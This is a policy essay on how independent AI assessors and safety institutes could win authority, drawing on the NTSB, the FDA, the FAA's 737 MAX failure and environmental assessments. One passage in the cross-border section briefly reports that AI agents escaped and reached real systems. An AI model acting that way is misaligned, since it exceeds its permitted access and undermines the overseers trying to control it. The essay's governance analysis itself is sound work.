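An assessor can carry out all of these duties without anyone acting on its reports. A law can give the assessor a mandate, but officials, companies and foreign governments decide for themselves whether to believe its findings.

### Why some assessments changed policy

A five-year research programme on this question led to the book *Global Environmental Assessments*. Its opening chapter, *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006), introduces nine case studies on subjects from climate negotiations to farmers' planting decisions in Zimbabwe.

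In almost every case the researchers studied, the report mattered less than the process around it, in which scientists, officials and others gathered data, argued and explained results to one another. For example, Poland and Bulgaria responded differently to assessments that the European Union and the World Bank had commissioned. The case study attributes this to differences in how the assessors worked, from collecting data to writing the final report. The researchers had expected a report's content and its authors' links to policymakers to explain most of its influence, but they changed their minds halfway through the project.

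Political context can matter more than anything the assessors do. Assessments of acid rain gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because that context changed. A 1985 climate assessment from Villach, Austria, transformed the international debate after earlier ones had failed, also largely because of the political context. A new AI assessor might therefore do good work for years before anyone uses it, so a government shouldn't close the assessor just because ministers ignored its first two reports.

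Having authors from many countries isn't enough to win recognition either. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which had authors from over 80 countries but whose organisers worked independently of the biodiversity treaty, as Cash and Clark (2001) describe in *From science to policy*. The National Academies' *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) reports that global change assessments matter less to decision-makers in developing countries than in industrialised ones. This is a problem for the UN's AI panel because its work should be most valuable to governments that cannot test models themselves.

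Clark and colleagues chose their cases to explore ideas rather than test them. Their practical advice is still sensible. They recommend concentrating on the process, planning for several audiences, working through existing networks and expecting influence to take time.

### The NTSB: influence without power

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, and major accidents on railways, roads, water and pipelines. It cannot force anyone to follow its safety recommendations, but recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 it has closed, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025).

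That figure is a little flattering, because the NTSB itself decides whether a response is good enough and the rate leaves out open recommendations. If nobody ever acted on those, the rate across all of the more than 15,700 recommendations the agency has issued would be roughly two-thirds.

Two legal rules help the National Transportation Safety Board. The first requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days, with a timetable for anything the department will adopt and reasons for anything it refuses (PolicyRisk, *Secretary of Transportation's Responses to Safety Recommendations*, 2026).

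The duty to reply lets the public see who refused and why, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. In 2025 the department's agencies took acceptable action on 27 of the 33 recommendations that the NTSB closed (82%). Everyone else, whom the duty doesn't cover, did so on 86 of 92 (93%). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took acceptable action on only nine of 15, and another 60 recommendations to it remained open with a response that the NTSB considered unacceptable. Regulators may receive harder requests, since a new rule can affect a whole industry. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found hundreds of recommendations waiting for years while agencies debated whether the benefits justified the costs.

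The other rule, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Manufacturers, airlines and unions contribute experts to the fact-finding, and they can be more open if a victim's lawyer cannot quote the NTSB's conclusions against them.

Lawyers can generally still use the underlying facts, but there are disputes over what counts as factual. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a judge excluded a report despite the argument that its factual information was admissible.

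An official investigator of AI incidents should have both rules, as long as victims can still get the logs and test data. The court rule would be wrong for a verifier that clears models before release, because victims may need the verifier's report to show that the verifier was careless.

Much of the NTSB's influence comes before it makes any formal recommendation. In 2025 it counted 356 safety improvements made before that stage. After a streetcar derailed near Boston, for instance, investigators told the transit authority that cameras would have helped them find the cause, and the authority began installing cameras. This fits Clark and colleagues' finding that the process matters more than the report.

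Congress moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because an accident might reveal the department's own failures. The NTSB has used that independence to criticize other parts of government. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight in January 2024, the NTSB found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and it named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause. It has also published an analysis of where a bill in Congress falls short of its recommendations, even though Congress controls the agency's budget.

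The NTSB's influence has limits. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. But in July 2026, six months after its final report made 50 recommendations, the NTSB (2026) complained that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the gaps. An assessor with no powers can get quick action on a simple danger but may wait a long time for expensive changes.

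### How the FDA's reputation widened its powers

In 1960 a drug company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The agency had 60 days to object, after which the company could start selling. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thousands of children in other countries were born with these defects, but very few in the United States were. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

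The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's power came mainly from its reputation among doctors, scientists, companies and politicians. In the 1950s, FDA staff had already begun to judge whether drugs worked, so the 1962 law partly confirmed this practice. Other countries later adopted many of the agency's ideas about how to test drugs.

Kelsey was also lucky. She didn't know about the birth defects when she first refused, and her early doubts were about weak data and then nerve damage. But the agency could benefit from that luck because she insisted on evidence.

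A reputation for caution can damage an assessor's standing with a different audience. In the 1980s, AIDS activists protested that the FDA was keeping promising drugs from dying people, and the agency created faster routes to treatment. It might have lost much of its public support if it had treated every complaint about delay as an attack on safety.

### How the FAA lost foreign regulators' deference

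For decades other countries largely accepted the FAA's judgement of American aircraft instead of repeating its work. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both crashes, software pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

China grounded the aircraft on 11 March. That same day, the FAA told foreign regulators that the aircraft was still airworthy. The European Union and many others grounded it on 12 March. The FAA followed on 13 March, hours after Canada, and said that new evidence had linked the two crashes.

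The FAA already had evidence of the danger, so it had less reason than usual to wait for more. After the first 737 MAX crash, its staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It had also delegated much of the original certification work to Boeing employees, so foreign regulators had good reason to wonder whether they were accepting the FAA's judgement or Boeing's.

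The FAA then invited nine foreign aviation authorities to help review how it had certified the 737 MAX. It let the plane fly again in November 2020, but Europe's regulator carried out its own test flights and waited until January 2021. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights until January 2023, though trade disputes may have contributed to the delay.

### What an AI assessor can copy

The NTSB and the FDA both benefited from findings that other people could see were right. UK AISI has begun to build such a record by finding faults in GPT-5 that OpenAI then fixed. But Americans could see the harm Kelsey had prevented because other countries had sold thalidomide, whereas developers often release an AI model in many countries at once. If they fix a fault before release, nobody learns what harm it would have done. An AI assessor should therefore build its early reputation on findings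 that others can confirm quickly, such as a safeguard failure that a second team can reproduce.

An assessor's willingness to contradict its sponsor is harder to demonstrate. METR has contradicted Anthropic, which controls its access. A public institute cannot arrange a disagreement with its minister, but it can publish on fixed dates whether the results are awkward or welcome.

People who must accept an assessment should take part in it early. Manufacturers take part early in NTSB investigations, whereas the FAA brought in foreign regulators only after losing their confidence. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the public also needs a role, because people won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. If separate assessors handle those subjects, the frontier assessor should at least name them. Participation doesn't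 guarantee acceptance, however. The United States voted against a UN panel that had two American members.

An assessor that makes a serious mistake should correct it in public and invite its critics to help find the cause. The FAA did this in its review of the 737 MAX, and most of the countries that had grounded the plane eventually let it fly again.

Three famous agencies are not enough to prove that these habits produce authority, because other agencies may have had the same habits and remained obscure. Most of the habits are still worth adopting because they also improve the findings.

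### Whom the public trusts

Kalkar and colleagues cite two American surveys from 2025. In one, 56% of respondents trusted "independent subject matter experts" to develop guardrails for AI. In the other, 67% had a positive impression of independent verification organisations, and 70% considered them an important first step. Fathom, the would-be verifier behind California's bill, published these figures and presumably paid for them, and it had an obvious interest in the answers.

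Quinnipiac University, which funds its own polls, found in 2026 that 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. This is better evidence because the question mentioned a drawback and the pollster had less to gain.

Neither survey shows that people would believe a particular assessor. It is easier to trust "independent experts" in general than a named body with a known funder and an unwelcome finding. A more useful survey would show half the respondents a warning and half a reassurance, each worded identically but attributed at random to a developer, a government institute, a licensed verifier or the UN panel. It should test both because people may believe a body's warnings and dismiss its reassurances. The survey's funder should have no stake in any of the four.

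### Recognition across borders

The United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and six other members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes. CEPA warns that companies could face competing standards if every government develops its own.

CEPA considers UK AISI respected in both Washington and Brussels. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, calls its partnership with the US government "very robust" and credits the two countries' long intelligence relationship. Bradley has reason to favor the institute, and the CEPA article's author is a Google Public Policy Fellow, while the institute tests Google's models. Even Bradley doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards.

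Governments can respect an institute without relying on its findings. CEPA gives no example of a government that cleared or restricted a model because of another country's finding. In November 2026 the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic its own questions about escaped agents, although UK AISI had recorded agents reaching real systems in July. National institutes seem to cooperate on research and methods more than they rely on one another's conclusions.

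In aviation, a foreign company can act on an investigator's findings even when the investigator has no power to enforce them. After a seaplane crash killed ten people, the NTSB sent recommendations to the Canadian manufacturer De Havilland and to the American and Canadian regulators. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page reports that the agency judged the company's response adequate in April 2026, though the company presumably also wanted to keep its American customers.

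AI institutes should begin by exchanging warnings, which require less trust than reassurances. A government that receives a false warning loses some time checking it, but one that relies on a false reassurance may let in a dangerous model. Bradley can even imagine sharing warnings with China about a model that could help build a biological weapon.

The next step would be for the institutes to accept one another's test results while each government still decides what to allow. Every year the institutes could test the same model, with faults planted in it, and compare what they found. An agreement should let each member repeat any test and require an institute to tell the others within 24 hours if it withdraws a finding. Otherwise the institutes might discover, as the FAA's partners did, that they had all relied on work none of them had checked.

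### One official voice or several

A single assessor gives ministers a clear answer and developers one set of requests. It is also easy to hold responsible. But if it misses something, everyone who relies on it will miss it too.

Several assessors catch more serious faults than one, but the gain is smaller when they tend to miss the same faults. Three assessors that each miss 20% of serious faults would all miss only 0.8% if their mistakes were independent. But if half of each assessor's misses are faults that the standard tests cannot detect, all three will miss those, and the combined rate will be just over 10%. Adding an assessor with different methods is therefore more useful than adding another that runs the standard tests.

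Having more than one assessor risks assessor shopping, and it also lets each party cite the finding it likes. In the dispute over glyphosate, one side cited IARC and the other cited the pesticide regulators. Clark and colleagues found tentative evidence, from only one or two cases, that an assessment's influence depends on the information competing with it.

The best arrangement is to have several assessors but only one official finding on each question. A government should name a lead assessor for each question and require it to answer serious findings from the others. EU food law has a useful precedent. When the European Food Safety Authority and another EU scientific body disagree on substance, they must either resolve the disagreement or publish a joint document explaining it and the uncertainties. The rule didn't help when the Authority disagreed with the International Agency for Research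 on Cancer, which is not an EU body.

For AI, the rules could work as follows (the deadlines are suggestions):

1. Before testing, the assessors agree on the model version, the harm, the period and the limit, so that they answer the same question.
2. If their findings conflict, they exchange evidence, and each repeats the other's most important test within 14 days.
3. If they still disagree, they publish a joint statement within 30 days. It gives both findings and explains whether the dispute is about the evidence, its interpretation or the assumptions.
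4. An assessor that took no part in either study reviews the dispute. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar panel for contested findings and would keep unresolved points in the record.
5. Until the review ends, but for no more than 60 days, the regulator acts on the more worrying finding.
6. Any official or developer who cites one finding in a formal document must cite the other.

The fifth rule is the most open to abuse, because one careless assessor could delay a safe model for two months. The regulator should apply it only to assessors it has licensed or appointed, and only to severe harms. Governments that don't accept a common lead assessor could still use the first three rules, which don't require anyone to give up a decision.

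### Signs of authority and signs of failure

The easiest measure of an assessor's authority is the share of its recommendations that people adopt, but an assessor can raise that share by asking only for easy changes. The NTSB's poor results with the FAA partly reflect its willingness to keep making difficult requests. Anyone judging an assessor should therefore look at who acted and how burdensome the changes were.

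| What to watch | Sign of authority | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts on findings | Companies and agencies that lose something by doing so | Only those who wanted to act anyway |
| Official replies | They arrive on time, and refusals include reasons | Requests stay open for years |
| Foreign governments | They use its test results and check a sample | They repeat all its work or restrict a model first |
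| Critics | They dispute its evidence | They dispute its right to exist |
| Its sponsor | It sometimes publishes findings the sponsor dislikes | Its findings always match the sponsor's policy |
| Mistakes | It announces them first | Journalists or rivals reveal them |
| Staff | Experts join and stay | Senior posts stay empty |

A fall in staffing can give an early warning, because an organisation may keep up its output for a while after people leave. The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* shows a drop from a high of 445 employees in fiscal year 2024 to 416 in September 2025, with more departures expected. Yet the agency adopted 18% more investigation reports in 2025 than in 2024. If the losses continue, slower investigations would probably be the first visible damage.
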